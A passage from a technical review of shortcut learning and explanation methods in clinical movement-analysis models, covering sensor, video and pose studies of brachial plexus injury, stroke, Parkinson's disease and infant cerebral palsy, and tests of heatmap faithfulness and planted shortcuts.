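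The participants stood and moved one hand to the mouth, the back of the neck or the spine 12 times in a row at their own pace, then repeated the task with the other arm. A physiotherapist graded each task on the Mallet scale, which runs from I (little or no ability to do the movement) to V (normal). The researchers calculated 54 features per task from the sensor data, each comparing the affected arm with the other arm. They compared chest movement while the affected arm did the task with chest movement while the other arm did it. They then kept the six features that changed most with the Mallet grade, provided the trend was clear enough.

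| Task | Chest features | Upper-arm features | Hand features | Grades matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand to mouth | 4 | 1 | 1 | 23 of 30 |
| Hand to neck | 2 | 2 | 2 | 23 of 30 |
| Hand to spine | 2 | 1 | 3 | 21 of 28 |

Leypold and colleagues found it remarkable that a sensor on the chest was so informative about bringing a hand to the mouth. Shortcuts are an unlikely explanation. The study compares each child's two arms under the same conditions, so differences between children in height, build or sensor position largely cancel out. Accelerometers are also unaffected by blur or by an arm blocking a camera's view of the body.

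The researchers interpret the chest signals as compensation, since clinicians know that many of these patients move the trunk to help the arm. The hand-to-spine task fits this interpretation, because the researchers suspect it offers fewer ways to compensate, and its two chest features had the weakest trends of the six. The score also hardly distinguished the task's three lowest grades, which had medians of 29, 36 and 32 out of 100.

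Alternatively, the chest may shake passively when the arm moves. A child who moves the affected arm more slowly would then produce a different chest signal without compensating. Scoring trunk movement separately could distinguish compensation from passive shaking, but the Mallet scale does not score trunk movement, and the study had no other measure of it.

The number of matched grades is also probably too high, because the researchers chose the features and set the boundaries between groups using the same participants they then graded. All ten people with grade V in each task were healthy volunteers, so part of the trend across grades may come from the difference between patients and volunteers rather than the severity of the injury.

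### When trunk movement is the target

Therapists often want to detect trunk movement in stroke patients so that they can correct it. Mesquita, Cóias and colleagues, in *Frame-Level Real-Time Assessment of Stroke Rehabilitation Exercises from Video-Level Labeled Data*, trained models to do this with 1,260 videos of 18 patients. The patients did five exercises, such as pretending to brush their hair, in a chair 2.5 metres from the camera. Three therapists identified compensation in 538 of the videos. Common forms of compensation are leaning the trunk too far, raising the shoulder and bending the head.

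Even in this setting, trunk movement is not always compensation. One exercise imitates putting on socks, which requires everyone to lean forward, so a model has to take the task into account. The best model had an average AUROC of 0.73 on patients who were not in its training data, but its AUROC varied greatly between patients (standard deviation 0.20).

The researchers also made heatmaps across joints and frames. One method uses the gradient, which is the change in the model's output for a tiny change in one input. Another, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one:

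relevance of input i = (x(i) − b(i)) × average gradient of input i along the path,

where x(i) is the real value and b(i) is the baseline value.

Suppose a model's compensation score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the trunk leans from 0 to 10 cm, and then stays at 1. For a patient who leans 20 cm, leaning slightly more or less doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, and a method that uses only the gradient at that point gives the trunk no relevance. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from no lean to 20 cm. The gradient is 0.1 per cm for the first half of the path and zero for the second, so the average is 0.05 per cm. Multiplying this by 20 cm gives the trunk a relevance of 1, which is the full score.

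In the published example, a patient brushes their hair with the left arm, and the model labels the movement as compensation. The paper's caption gives only the model's decision, not whether it was correct. The heatmap highlights the elbow, wrist and fingers of that arm more strongly than for a normal movement, which Mesquita and colleagues interpret as a sign of compensation. But the common forms of compensation they list involve the trunk, shoulder and head, so this heatmap might surprise a therapist as much as the trunk ranking surprised the neurologist.

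The hand could stand out in the heatmap for several ordinary reasons. A patient who compensates may move the hand along an unusual path. The researchers measured each joint from its own starting position, so leaning the trunk also changes the hand's measured position. Integrated gradients also tends to assign more relevance to joints that travel far. If the baseline is the starting position and the average gradients are equal, a wrist that moves 50 cm receives ten times as much relevance as a shoulder that moves 5 cm. The heatmap therefore can't show whether the model detected the lean itself or its effect on the hand.

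The researchers tested whether the heatmaps highlighted the moments when patients compensated. They added up the relevance of all the joints in each frame, labelled the frames with high totals as compensation, and trained a second model on those labels. With integrated gradients, the second model's AUROC against the therapists' frame-by-frame labels was 0.72 for new patients. With plain gradients from the same video model, it was 0.53 to 0.55. Training directly on the therapists' labels gave 0.69, which was not significantly different from 0.72.

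This is reasonable evidence that the better heatmaps contain useful information about when patients compensate. It does not show whether the heatmaps identify the right joints, because the second model's labels combine all the joints in a frame. To test that, therapists could mark which part of the body compensated in each video, and researchers could count how often the heatmap highlights the same part.

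### What an expert's surprise establishes

When a model relies on something an expert did not expect, the expert has good reason to investigate, but the expectation may be too narrow. Clinical scales often leave out real effects of a disease, as the Mallet scale leaves out compensation. If Leypold and colleagues had deleted every feature that did not come from the arm, they would have lost four of their six features for the hand-to-mouth task.

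The opposite mistake is to accept a feature because it sounds right. In *Interpretable Video Analysis for Movement Disorders*, Martínez-García-Peña, Koens and colleagues (2025) used videos of finger tapping to distinguish 18 people with essential tremor, which is rhythmic, from 18 with cortical myoclonus, which causes irregular jerks. They report that their models chose features that can separate oscillating from sporadic movement, as they would expect from the two diseases. One feature, whether a signal's variance was larger than its standard deviation, was enough to diagnose 30 of the 36 patients correctly.

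The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is the larger of the two whenever the standard deviation is above 1. The feature therefore tests whether a signal varies widely, not whether it varies rhythmically. A smooth oscillation between −1.5 and 1.5 passes (variance 1.13), and so does a signal that stays at 0 but jumps to 5 in one frame out of 20 (variance 1.19).

The result also depends on the units. If the signal is a position in pixels, doubling the distance to the camera halves the measured oscillation and reduces its variance to 0.28, so the same tremor fails the test. The two groups of patients may still differ in how much they move, which would make the feature a real sign. But a neurologist who was told only that the model separates rhythmic from irregular movement would have no reason to ask about the camera's distance.

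## Parkinson's disease from raw video: appearance or movement

Most of the models described so far received keypoints, forces or sensor signals. A network given raw video may rely on skin, clothing, lighting or background, but some developers accept that risk because keypoints may omit signs of disease that nobody has thought to measure. Yang, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning of Parkinson's movement from video, without human-defined measures*, hoped to find such signs in finger tapping, a standard test in which the patient taps index finger and thumb together as widely and quickly as possible.

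### Finger tapping from pixels

The researchers used a smartphone on a tripod to film the hands of 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 37 controls, which gave 152 usable videos. They cropped each video to a rectangle that contained the hand throughout, shrank it to 80 × 60 pixels and converted it to greyscale. This removed colour and most of the room, but differences in lighting remained. The researchers rescaled brightness with values calculated from the whole training set, so a dim video stayed darker than a bright one.

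They then cut the videos into 3,148 overlapping one-second clips and trained a three-dimensional convolutional network on them. Each unit in this kind of network detects a small pattern that spans several frames as well as an area of the picture, such as an edge moving downwards. They divided the participants into six groups, keeping all of each person's clips in the same group. They trained on four groups, used a fifth for validation and tested on the sixth, then rotated the groups.

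Accuracy fell from 0.91 on the training clips to 0.69 on the test clips, and AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Labelling every clip "Parkinson's" would have given an accuracy of 0.52. The gap suggests that the network had partly memorised the training participants, which is easy with 20 million parameters and about 40 clips of each person.

Testing on new people can reveal memorisation, but not a shortcut that works across the whole dataset. The patients averaged 68 years and the controls 56, and 27 of the 40 patients were men, compared with 13 of the 37 controls. A rule that calls every man a patient and every woman a control would be right for 51 of the 77 people, or 66%, almost as often as the network. If ages were normally distributed in each group, age alone would give an AUROC of about 0.71. The network might pick up age or sex from thick fingers, a ring or a sleeve, which may be visible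 even in a small grey picture of a hand, and older people may also tap differently. Yang and colleagues name age and sex as possible confounders, but we cannot tell from their accuracy figures how much the network relied on either rather than on signs of the disease.

In an earlier study with some of the same participants, 21 specialists guessed from the videos who had Parkinson's and were right 70% of the time. The task is evidently hard, so the network's 69% is respectable. But the specialists and the network may have used different evidence, and the specialists could also have noticed that a hand looked older.

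### How to compute a class activation map

To see what the network had learned, the researchers made heatmaps that they call class activation maps. In its original form, such a map shows where the last convolutional layer found evidence for a class, such as "patient". Kolarik, Sarnovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability of deep learning models in medical video analysis*, give the calculation. Each unit u in that layer responds with a strength f(u, x, y) at each position (x, y) in the picture. The network first adds up each unit's responses over all positions:

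F(u) = Σ f(u, x, y).

It then multiplies each total by a learned weight w(u) and adds the results over all units to get the score for the class:

S = Σ w(u) × F(u).

The map uses the same weights but keeps the positions separate:

M(x, y) = Σ w(u) × f(u, x, y), summed over the units.

The values in the map therefore add up to the score. The example below has two units and three positions.

| | Unit A (weight 2) | Unit B (weight −1) | Map value |
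|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb | 3 | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Fingers | 1 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Background | 1 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The score is 2 × 5 − 3 = 7, and the thumb accounts for most of it. Both units respond to the fingers, but the evidence for and against the class cancels out, so the fingers get a value of zero.

This formula works only if the network adds up each unit's responses just before its final layer. A later version, Grad-CAM, does not require this. It weights each unit by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that unit's responses, and sets negative values in the finished map to zero. Yang and colleagues' network does not add up its responses in this way, and they also used gradients, but of the output with respect to the input picture.

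### The dropping thumb

The researchers picked the five units in the last convolutional layer whose strongest responses differed most between patients and controls. They mapped these units for one patient and one control, and plotted when each unit responded. From these, they concluded that two units tracked tapping speed, which fits the usual description of the disease. Another followed the thumb, which appeared to drop in the patient. The researchers write that in the Parkinson's group the thumb and finger moved apart and back together, whereas in controls the thumb extended once and then stayed still while the finger tapped against it. They knew of no clinician who had noticed this difference before.

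The thumb movement, if it is real, is the kind of sign the study set out to find, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers chose the five units by their responses to the training videos, which the network had partly memorised, and both mapped videos came from the training set. The units may therefore fail to separate new participants.

The maps also don't show whether the thumb's appearance or its movement mattered. Suppose a patch of the thumb has a brightness of 5 in one frame and 8 in the next. A unit that adds the two frames responds with 13, and a unit that subtracts the first from the second responds with 3. The first unit detects bright skin and the second detects change, but both mark the thumb. We could tell them apart only if the thumb kept still. If the patch stayed at 5, the units would respond with 10 and 0. Yang and colleagues found a unit in the last convolutional layer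 that seemed to respond to stationary patches of skin.

According to Kolarik and colleagues, this is a general weakness of heatmap methods that developers have carried over from images to video. Such methods treat space and time together, so they cannot clearly separate the role of motion. One method, selective relevance, aims to do so, and its developers report clearer explanations of movement. An ordinary map is still useful when it marks the wrong place. Kolarik and colleagues show one for a model that relied on the edge of the image instead of the lungs. A map that marks the hand in a hand test is much less informative, because skin, rings and lighting are in the same place as the movement. (Whether a map reflects the network's computation at all is a further question, which the infant movement studies tested.)

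Researchers could test the thumb directly by measuring its movement in all 152 videos with pose estimation, then comparing patients with controls of the same age and sex. Yang and colleagues recommend testing it with conventional statistics.

### Still and moving features in online face videos

Another way to separate appearance from movement is to give a model only one of them. Almushrafy (2026) did this in *Interpretable Temporal Facial-Region Motion Analysis for In-the-Wild Parkinson's Disease Video Classification*, using YouTubePD, a public collection of YouTube videos of people with and without Parkinson's. The disease often reduces facial expression, a sign called hypomimia. The models received only the outlines of 14 regions of the face in each frame, not pixels, so skin and lighting could affect them only through errors in the outlines. The outlines still contained information about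 face shape, head position and framing.

Almushrafy described each region by ten numbers, such as its position, width and area, and prepared them in several ways:

- Raw features use the coordinates as they are.
- Normalised features divide them by the width or height of the whole face in that frame.
- Static features summarise a region's position and shape over the video.
- Velocity features summarise how much these numbers change from one frame to the next.
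- Relative velocity subtracts the average change of all 14 regions, which reduces the effect of head and camera movement.

The models trained on 71 videos. The test set contained 21 videos labelled as Parkinson's and 145 controls. The table shows the results for random forests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on patients and controls, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

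| Features | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Patient videos found (of 21) | False alarms (of 145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised velocity | 0.826 | 0.855 | 16 | 16 |
| Normalised static and velocity | 0.799 | 0.833 | 15 | 17 |
| Normalised relative velocity | 0.764 | 0.850 | 14 | 20 |
| Normalised static | 0.709 | 0.755 | 15 | 43 |
| Raw static and velocity | 0.706 | 0.771 | 14 | 37 |

Comparing static features with velocity tests for appearance shortcuts because static features, such as the average width of the mouth, don't require the face to move. If they had done as well as velocity, the models could have reached their scores from face shape, pose and framing alone. The static features did worse, and adding them to velocity did not help. The static model found almost as many of the patients as the velocity model, but it wrongly flagged 43 controls, compared with 16 for the velocity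 model.

Normalisation also improved the combined features. If differences in framing between the two groups' videos had helped the models, removing information about framing should have lowered the score. But the type of model matters, since logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.801 with the raw features.

With only 21 patient videos, all these figures are uncertain. By a standard approximation, the 95% margin of error on an AUROC of 0.855 is about ±0.10, as large as the gap between velocity and static features. Almushrafy repeated the best analysis with ten random seeds and got nearly the same AUROC, but this measures only the randomness of training, not the effect of having so few patients.

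The static features also captured some movement, because they included the standard deviation, minimum and maximum over the video. For example, smiling increases a person's maximum mouth width. The AUROC of 0.755 therefore probably overstates what appearance alone could achieve. Using only the averages, or a single frame, would separate appearance from movement more cleanly.

A good result with velocity features doesn't rule out every shortcut, because movement can also be misleading. If one group's videos contain more talking, for instance because they are interviews, the mouth will move more whatever the diagnosis. Subtracting the average movement removes camera shake but not speech. Velocity here means change per frame, so the same smile looks half as fast at 60 frames a second as at 30. As with the walking skeletons, dividing each frame by the size of the face in it can add false movement,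 for example when a turning head makes the face look narrower.

Almushrafy also used grouped permutation importance. Variation in velocity mattered most, and region 10 was the most important region. A neurologist could not easily judge whether that makes sense, because Almushrafy could not confirm which part of the face each number refers to. Permutation importance also does not show whether the model associated Parkinson's with a stiller face, as expected from hypomimia, or with a more restless one.

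### Removing the background

When a model receives pixels, researchers can test whether it relies on the background by blacking out everything except the person and training it again. Ali, Hernandez and colleagues did this in *Spatio-Temporal Attention and Magnification for Classification of Parkinson's Disease from Videos*, using webcam videos of 206 people with Parkinson's and 139 without it doing four hand tests. The participants recorded themselves, mostly at home. The team had recruited patients through clinics, support groups and mailing lists, and many of the others through Facebook advertisements and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, so the two groups could have had different homes and computers.

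The team hid the background in the videos with the tool that Microsoft Teams uses for calls. They also tried keeping only the frames in which the person was doing the test. The table shows accuracy for their best type of feature, which amplifies small movements. Always answering "Parkinson's" would have been 59.7% accurate.

| Test | Whole video | Background removed | Irrelevant frames removed | Both removed |
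|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger tapping | 58.1% | 59.9% | 69.4% | 81.1% |
| Opening and closing the hand | 55.5% | 70.3% | 66.3% | 82.5% |
| Turning the hand over | 55.5% | 70.7% | 70.1% | 77.0% |
| Holding the arms still | 57.4% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Removing the background raised accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons, whereas it should lower the accuracy of a model that depends on the background. The comparisons covered three types of feature and four tests, with and without the irrelevant frames. The exception was finger tapping with unamplified pixels, where accuracy fell from 65.4% to 57.8%.

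This is good evidence that the background mostly hindered the model. But the design of the features already made it unlikely that the model could use a static background, such as wallpaper, as a shortcut. Ali and colleagues measured how each part of the picture varied over time and then averaged over the picture, so an unchanging wall could contribute very little. Their result mainly concerns moving backgrounds, such as a relative walking past, and would not apply to a network that takes whole frames as input. Removing the background also leaves the person's clothes and build, along with any flicker at the edge of the cut-out, which may depend on the lighting.

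The reverse test is more direct. Researchers cover the person and train a model on the background alone, much as *Seeing Seizures* proposes with an empty cage. If that model beats chance on new people, the background contains a usable shortcut. The cover should be a plain rectangle of the same size in every video, because a person-shaped cut-out would reveal build and posture.

### One frame, or frames in the wrong order

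Showing a model a single video frame removes the movement but keeps the appearance, just as the one-pose test did with walking skeletons. If a model trained on single frames does nearly as well as one trained on whole clips, the whole-clip model's accuracy is no evidence that it uses movement.

A still frame can nonetheless contain traces of movement, such as the blur of a fast finger. In the tapping study, the crop is also a clue. The rectangle had to contain the hand throughout the video, so someone who tapped widely got a larger rectangle, and their hand looks smaller in every frame once the picture has shrunk to 80 × 60 pixels. To remove this clue from a single-frame test, researchers would have to crop each frame separately or use a rectangle of fixed size.

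Yang and colleagues' existing recordings could nearly provide such a test. Each video begins one second before the tapping, so its first clip shows the hand before it starts. If the network classified these clips as well as the rest, the tapping would be adding little to its accuracy. A good score would not prove that the network used a shortcut, because tremor or an unusual posture could also reveal the diagnosis in that second.

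Shuffling a clip puts all its frames in random order. This leaves lighting, skin and background unchanged but removes speed and rhythm. The numbers in the example below are the distances between finger and thumb, in centimetres, in eight successive frames.

| Tapping | Original order | What remains after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and wide | 0 4 0 4 0 4 0 4 | four 0s and four 4s |
| Slow and wide | 0 0 4 4 0 0 4 4 | four 0s and four 4s |
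| Fast and small | 0 2 0 2 0 2 0 2 | four 0s and four 2s |

After the frames are shuffled, a model can't distinguish fast from slow tapping, but it can still recognise small taps, which are a sign of Parkinson's. A model that does equally well on shuffled clips therefore doesn't need the order of the frames, but it may still be using a real sign. Comparing it with the single-frame model helps to check this, because one frame shows much less about the size of the taps than sixty do.

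Both tests are easier to interpret if researchers retrain the model on the altered clips. The original network was not trained on frozen or scrambled hands, so it might classify every frozen hand as Parkinson's because the lack of movement resembles extreme slowness. That result would reveal little about how it classifies ordinary videos. As with height, the drawback is that retraining shows what information is sufficient, not what the original network used.

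### Could recording quality predict the diagnosis?

Home videos vary greatly in quality, and the variation may not be random. Islam's *NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data* (2026) reports quality ratings for recordings from PARK, the website that also supplied the videos for Ali and colleagues. Raters judged 31% of 921 finger-tapping videos poor, 18% borderline and 51% good. Of 898 videos of people smiling, they judged 23% poor, 22% borderline and 55% good. Common faults included dim light, hands leaving the picture and participants sitting too far from the camera.

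Recording quality would be a shortcut if patients made worse recordings than controls and a model learned to recognise bad recordings. This could easily happen, because someone with a tremor may struggle to adjust a laptop, and someone who needs help may have a relative in the frame. Ali and colleagues saw participants talking to caregivers and family members in their videos.

The published ratings don't show whether recording quality differs between people with and without Parkinson's, because Islam does not break them down by diagnosis. Islam also trained models to rate quality automatically and found no significant difference in their error rates between the two groups, but similar error rates don't rule out a difference in quality. If 40 of 100 patients and 20 of 100 controls made poor recordings, a model that misjudged ten recordings in each group would have equal error rates, although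 quality would still predict the diagnosis.

The researchers have the data for a direct check, since they have both the quality measurements and the participants' own reports of their diagnosis. They could train a small model to predict Parkinson's from brightness, framing, the shape of the picture and the number of people visible. As with the height-only model, its score would be the baseline for a video model to exceed. They could also test the video model separately on good recordings.

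Discarding the poor recordings is riskier, because some of the quality criteria depend on the disease. Raters deducted points for too few taps or smiles, and Islam notes that hypomimia can make a smile hard to detect. They also deducted two points for a pause of more than five seconds during tapping, which was enough for a rating of "poor". But neurologists look for halting in this test, so a strict quality filter could remove some of the patients with the clearest signs.

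## Infant movement videos: testing the explanation itself

Cerebral palsy, the most common motor disability in childhood, affects about two in a thousand children. Clinicians can often predict it from how a baby moves. In the General Movements Assessment, a trained observer watches a video of the infant lying on its back, about three to five months after the due date, and looks for small "fidgety" movements, whose absence is a warning sign. The observer judges the overall impression rather than scoring individual joints, so there is no list of the right joints to check a model's explanation against.

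Researchers now train networks to make the same prediction from skeletons. A Norwegian team marked body points by hand in 20,000 video frames to train its pose estimation, according to *When a baby's small movements have big consequences* (2026), from Norwegian SciTech News. In *Choose Your Explanation* (2024), Tempel, Groos and colleagues call skeletons free of bias from body composition. The walking studies give good reason to doubt this, because limb proportions alone helped to identify people.

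### Do the marked joints matter?

*Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection* (Pellano, Strümke and colleagues, 2024) tests heatmaps for a model that the Norwegian team had already built. The data came from 557 infants at elevated risk of brain injury, filmed at 13 hospitals in Norway, Belgium, India and the United States. The model takes the median prediction of 70 networks (ten designs, each trained on seven portions of the data). Each network is a graph convolutional network, which repeatedly mixes each joint's values with those of neighbouring joints. Its inputs are the positions and velocities of 19 keypoints over five seconds, and the distances between keypoints.

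Among 139 test infants, the model correctly classified 15 of the 21 with cerebral palsy and 111 of the 118 without it, an accuracy of 90.6%. Predicting that no infant had cerebral palsy would have been 84.9% accurate.

The researchers compared class activation mapping (CAM) with Grad-CAM, applied to joints instead of pixels. They wanted to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. The basic test works like this:

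1. Rank the joints by their scores in the heatmap.
2. Shift the k highest-ranked joints slightly in random directions, run the model again, and record how far the predicted risk moves. Repeat this 50 times and average the changes.
3. Do the same with k joints from a random ranking.
4. Compare the two averages. If the heatmap is faithful, its joints should move the prediction more.
5. Repeat for every k from 1 to 19.

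If f(X) is the predicted risk for the original skeleton and f(X′) the risk after the shift, the two measures of faithfulness are

PGI = average of |f(X) − f(X′)| when X′ has the k highest-ranked joints shifted,

PGU = average of |f(X) − f(X′)| when X′ has all the other joints shifted.

PGI, the "prediction gap on important features", should be high, and PGU, the gap on unimportant features, should be low. When k is 3, PGU involves 16 joints, so comparing it directly with PGI would be unfair. The random ranking avoids this problem because it shifts the same number of joints as the heatmap does.

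Pellano and colleagues also measured stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input barely changes:

relative input stability = relative change in the explanation / relative change in the input.

*Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection* took the largest value over the 50 shifts, counting only those that left the predicted class the same. Two further measures divide by the change in the model's output or in its internal values. Zero is ideal for all of them. The paper's scores, shown below, are areas under a curve across all values of k.

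| Measure | Better if | CAM | Grad-CAM | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGI | Higher | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.701 |
| PGU | Lower | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| Stability against joint positions | Lower | 39.3 | 39.2 | 145.8 |
| Stability against distances between joints | Lower | 14.0 | 14.6 | 53.5 |
| Stability against velocities | Lower | 3.6 million | 2.9 million | 18.6 million |
| Stability against the output | Lower | 26,379 | 41,401 | 100,283 |
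| Stability against internal values | Lower | 22.5 | 24.2 | 99.1 |

Both methods beat random scores on every measure, and the researchers concluded that the explanations were reliable. The advantage in PGI is statistically significant but small. If the area counts one unit per joint, it spans 18 units, so shifting the joints that CAM marked moved the predicted risk by an average of 4.3 percentage points, against 3.9 for random joints. (The area understates the difference somewhat, because at high values of k every ranking shifts nearly the same joints.)

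Being more stable than random scores is even easier, because random scores change completely each time. A method that always marked the nose would be perfectly stable without explaining the model's predictions.

### A shift that leaves the movement unchanged

Each shift had the same size and direction in all the frames of a window. If a wrist is at 100, 104 and 107 pixels in three successive frames, shifting it by 3 pixels gives 103, 107 and 110, and the changes between frames are still 4 and 3. The test therefore altered the infant's posture and limb lengths by about 1% of its height but left the velocities essentially unchanged. This probably explains the stability scores in the millions, which come from dividing by a change close to zero. Pellano and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for studying joint velocity because it scored better on that measure, but the score only weakly supports their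 recommendation.

The sample also limits the result. The stability formulas require a correct prediction, so the researchers left out all 13 infants whom the model had misclassified. That matters because a shortcut often appears in the errors, as with the ten controls filmed in room A. Only 24 of the 160 windows came from infants with cerebral palsy, so the averages mostly describe explanations of healthy movement.

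Results also varied between networks when the researchers tested one of each design separately. For the tenth design, both methods had a lower PGI than random scores (0.680 for CAM and 0.621 for Grad-CAM, against 0.762). For the network with the highest AUROC on the test set, CAM did no better than random, while Grad-CAM did clearly better. A heatmap method that works on one network can evidently fail on another trained for the same task.

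*Opening the Black Box*, a thesis on this research, reports that CAM and Grad-CAM were less faithful than random scores in an earlier study of everyday actions by adults. In *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, Tempel, Adde and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the way that study shifted the joints. They ranked the joints with SHAP, then altered the network's connection weights for the chosen joints instead of the joints' coordinates. On both the infant data and the everyday actions, the joints that SHAP ranked highest affected accuracy most.

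### Speeding up the limbs

In a follow-up, *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2025) changed the movement itself. They made joints follow the same path faster or slower while keeping limb lengths realistic. They used 493 test windows with very high predicted risk and 493 with very low predicted risk. The table shows the median predicted risk before the change and after the speed change with the largest reported effect.

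| Windows | Joints changed | Before | After, joints chosen by CAM | After, joints chosen by Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Marked as important | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Low risk | All others | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| High risk | Marked as important | 0.89 | About 0.89 | Little change |
| High risk | All others | 0.89 | 0.15 | Below 0.20 |

In the high-risk windows, both methods marked the head, and Grad-CAM also marked the neck and shoulders. Changing the speed of those joints made almost no difference, but speeding up the rest of the body changed a high-risk prediction to a low-risk one. The rest of the body includes more joints, which would tend to make its effect larger, but this cannot explain why the marked joints had almost no effect. A clinician using these heatmaps would have examined the wrong part of the body, at least for speed. Changing joint angles gave the same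 pattern, with smaller effects.

The researchers suggest that their changes may not capture how the head moves, or that the model may depend mostly on the limbs. Another possible explanation is that each layer of the network mixes information from neighbouring joints, so by the last layer, where CAM takes its values, the numbers stored at the neck may largely describe the arms. Or the head's position could matter more than its speed. A head turned to one side stays turned when the researchers speed up its movement, and the heatmaps did better in the 2024 test, which changed positions.

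The group has now presented a software interface meant to explain predictions in clinicians' own terms (Adde, Finserås and colleagues, 2026, *Towards early automated detection of cerebral palsy*). Clearer wording will help only if the joints it describes are the ones the model uses.

### Planting a shortcut to see whether anyone finds it

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap may not reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. The infant studies could not test this because nobody knew whether the model used a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) solved this problem by planting shortcuts.

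They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In the training images of one class, such as children before puberty, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). To check that the model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how often it switched to the class trained with the signal. They classed a model as a shortcut model if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

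The researchers compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity, treating values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays, with four gradient-based methods of making heatmaps.

| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a tagged image, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
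| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models' maps of the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that heatmaps can reveal a visible shortcut if the user supplies an image that contains it. But the result in the second row is close to the first, so the maps also tended to mark the tag when the model ignored it. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore a reason to test the model, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut.

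The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no warning in this situation. The results for guided backpropagation support this conclusion, since the two models' maps looked very similar. For the other three methods the similarity was weak, but a user with only one model to check may not be able to interpret the difference, because they have no normal model to compare it with.

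None of the four methods reliably exposed the blurred background. The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how far a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it was less reliable at detecting the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for shortcut and normal models were statistically indistinguishable.

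They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. Some participants learned in advance which kinds of shortcut to look for. The table gives median ratings on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). "Influential images" are the training images that most affected a prediction.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warned |
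|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, heatmaps made people more doubtful, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a hospital from using the model.

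These experiments used still images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings extend to data such as time series. Researchers could test this with a planted shortcut. They could enlarge the skeleton of every infant with cerebral palsy by 5%, train a model without normalisation, and see whether anyone can tell from the heatmaps that the model is using size.

### Shortcuts spread over the whole body

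A heatmap can highlight a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, but height has no single location to highlight, because almost every joint is further from the pelvis in a taller person.

Suppose a model of adult movement uses 18 joints. For one tall patient, each joint adds 1 point to the score because it is further from the pelvis than average, and the right wrist adds another 3 because it moves very little. A faithful heatmap shows 4 points for the wrist and 1 for every other joint, which a neurologist would probably find convincing. The heatmap would also pass the basic test, since replacing the wrist's data with an average person's lowers the score by 4, and replacing any other joint's lowers it by 1. Yet height accounts for 18 of the 21 points. Resizing the whole skeleton to average height, with the movement unchanged, would remove those 18 points, but only someone who already suspected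 height would try it.

Without the wrist, the heatmap would highlight the whole body evenly. In the infant videos this could look like good clinical practice, because human observers also judge the whole body together. Real signs of cerebral palsy may also be spread across the body. *The 5000 Babies Project*, a feasibility study that reached a median AUROC of 0.82 from pose data, found that following single joints over time was less useful than measurements between joints or raw positions. An even heatmap could therefore reflect either a real sign or a shortcut.

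The infant model adjusts for body size, so size should matter less there. Tracking errors are a more likely diffuse shortcut, because jitter from a poor camera makes the whole body appear to move faster. In the 2025 experiments, faster limbs lowered the predicted risk, so infants filmed with such a camera might look healthier than they are. The model smooths the tracks first, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

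Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, partly answer Adebayo and colleagues. They asked whether explanations contain traces of a shortcut that people fail to see. For each planted signal, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on explanations from models it had not seen, where guessing would be right half the time.

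| Planted signal | Heatmaps | Influential images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Noise over every pixel | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |

Heatmaps did worst on the noise, the most similar of the three to height, but still did much better than chance. For images of the planted class that did not contain the noise, the classifier was right 85.7% of the time from heatmaps alone. So heatmaps often contain the information, even where a person would see nothing odd.

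It is harder to see how a clinic could use the classifier. It learned from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted into shortcut and normal, all with the same planted signal. Someone who could prepare such a collection for height would already suspect height and could test for it directly.

### Using a heatmap to choose the next experiment

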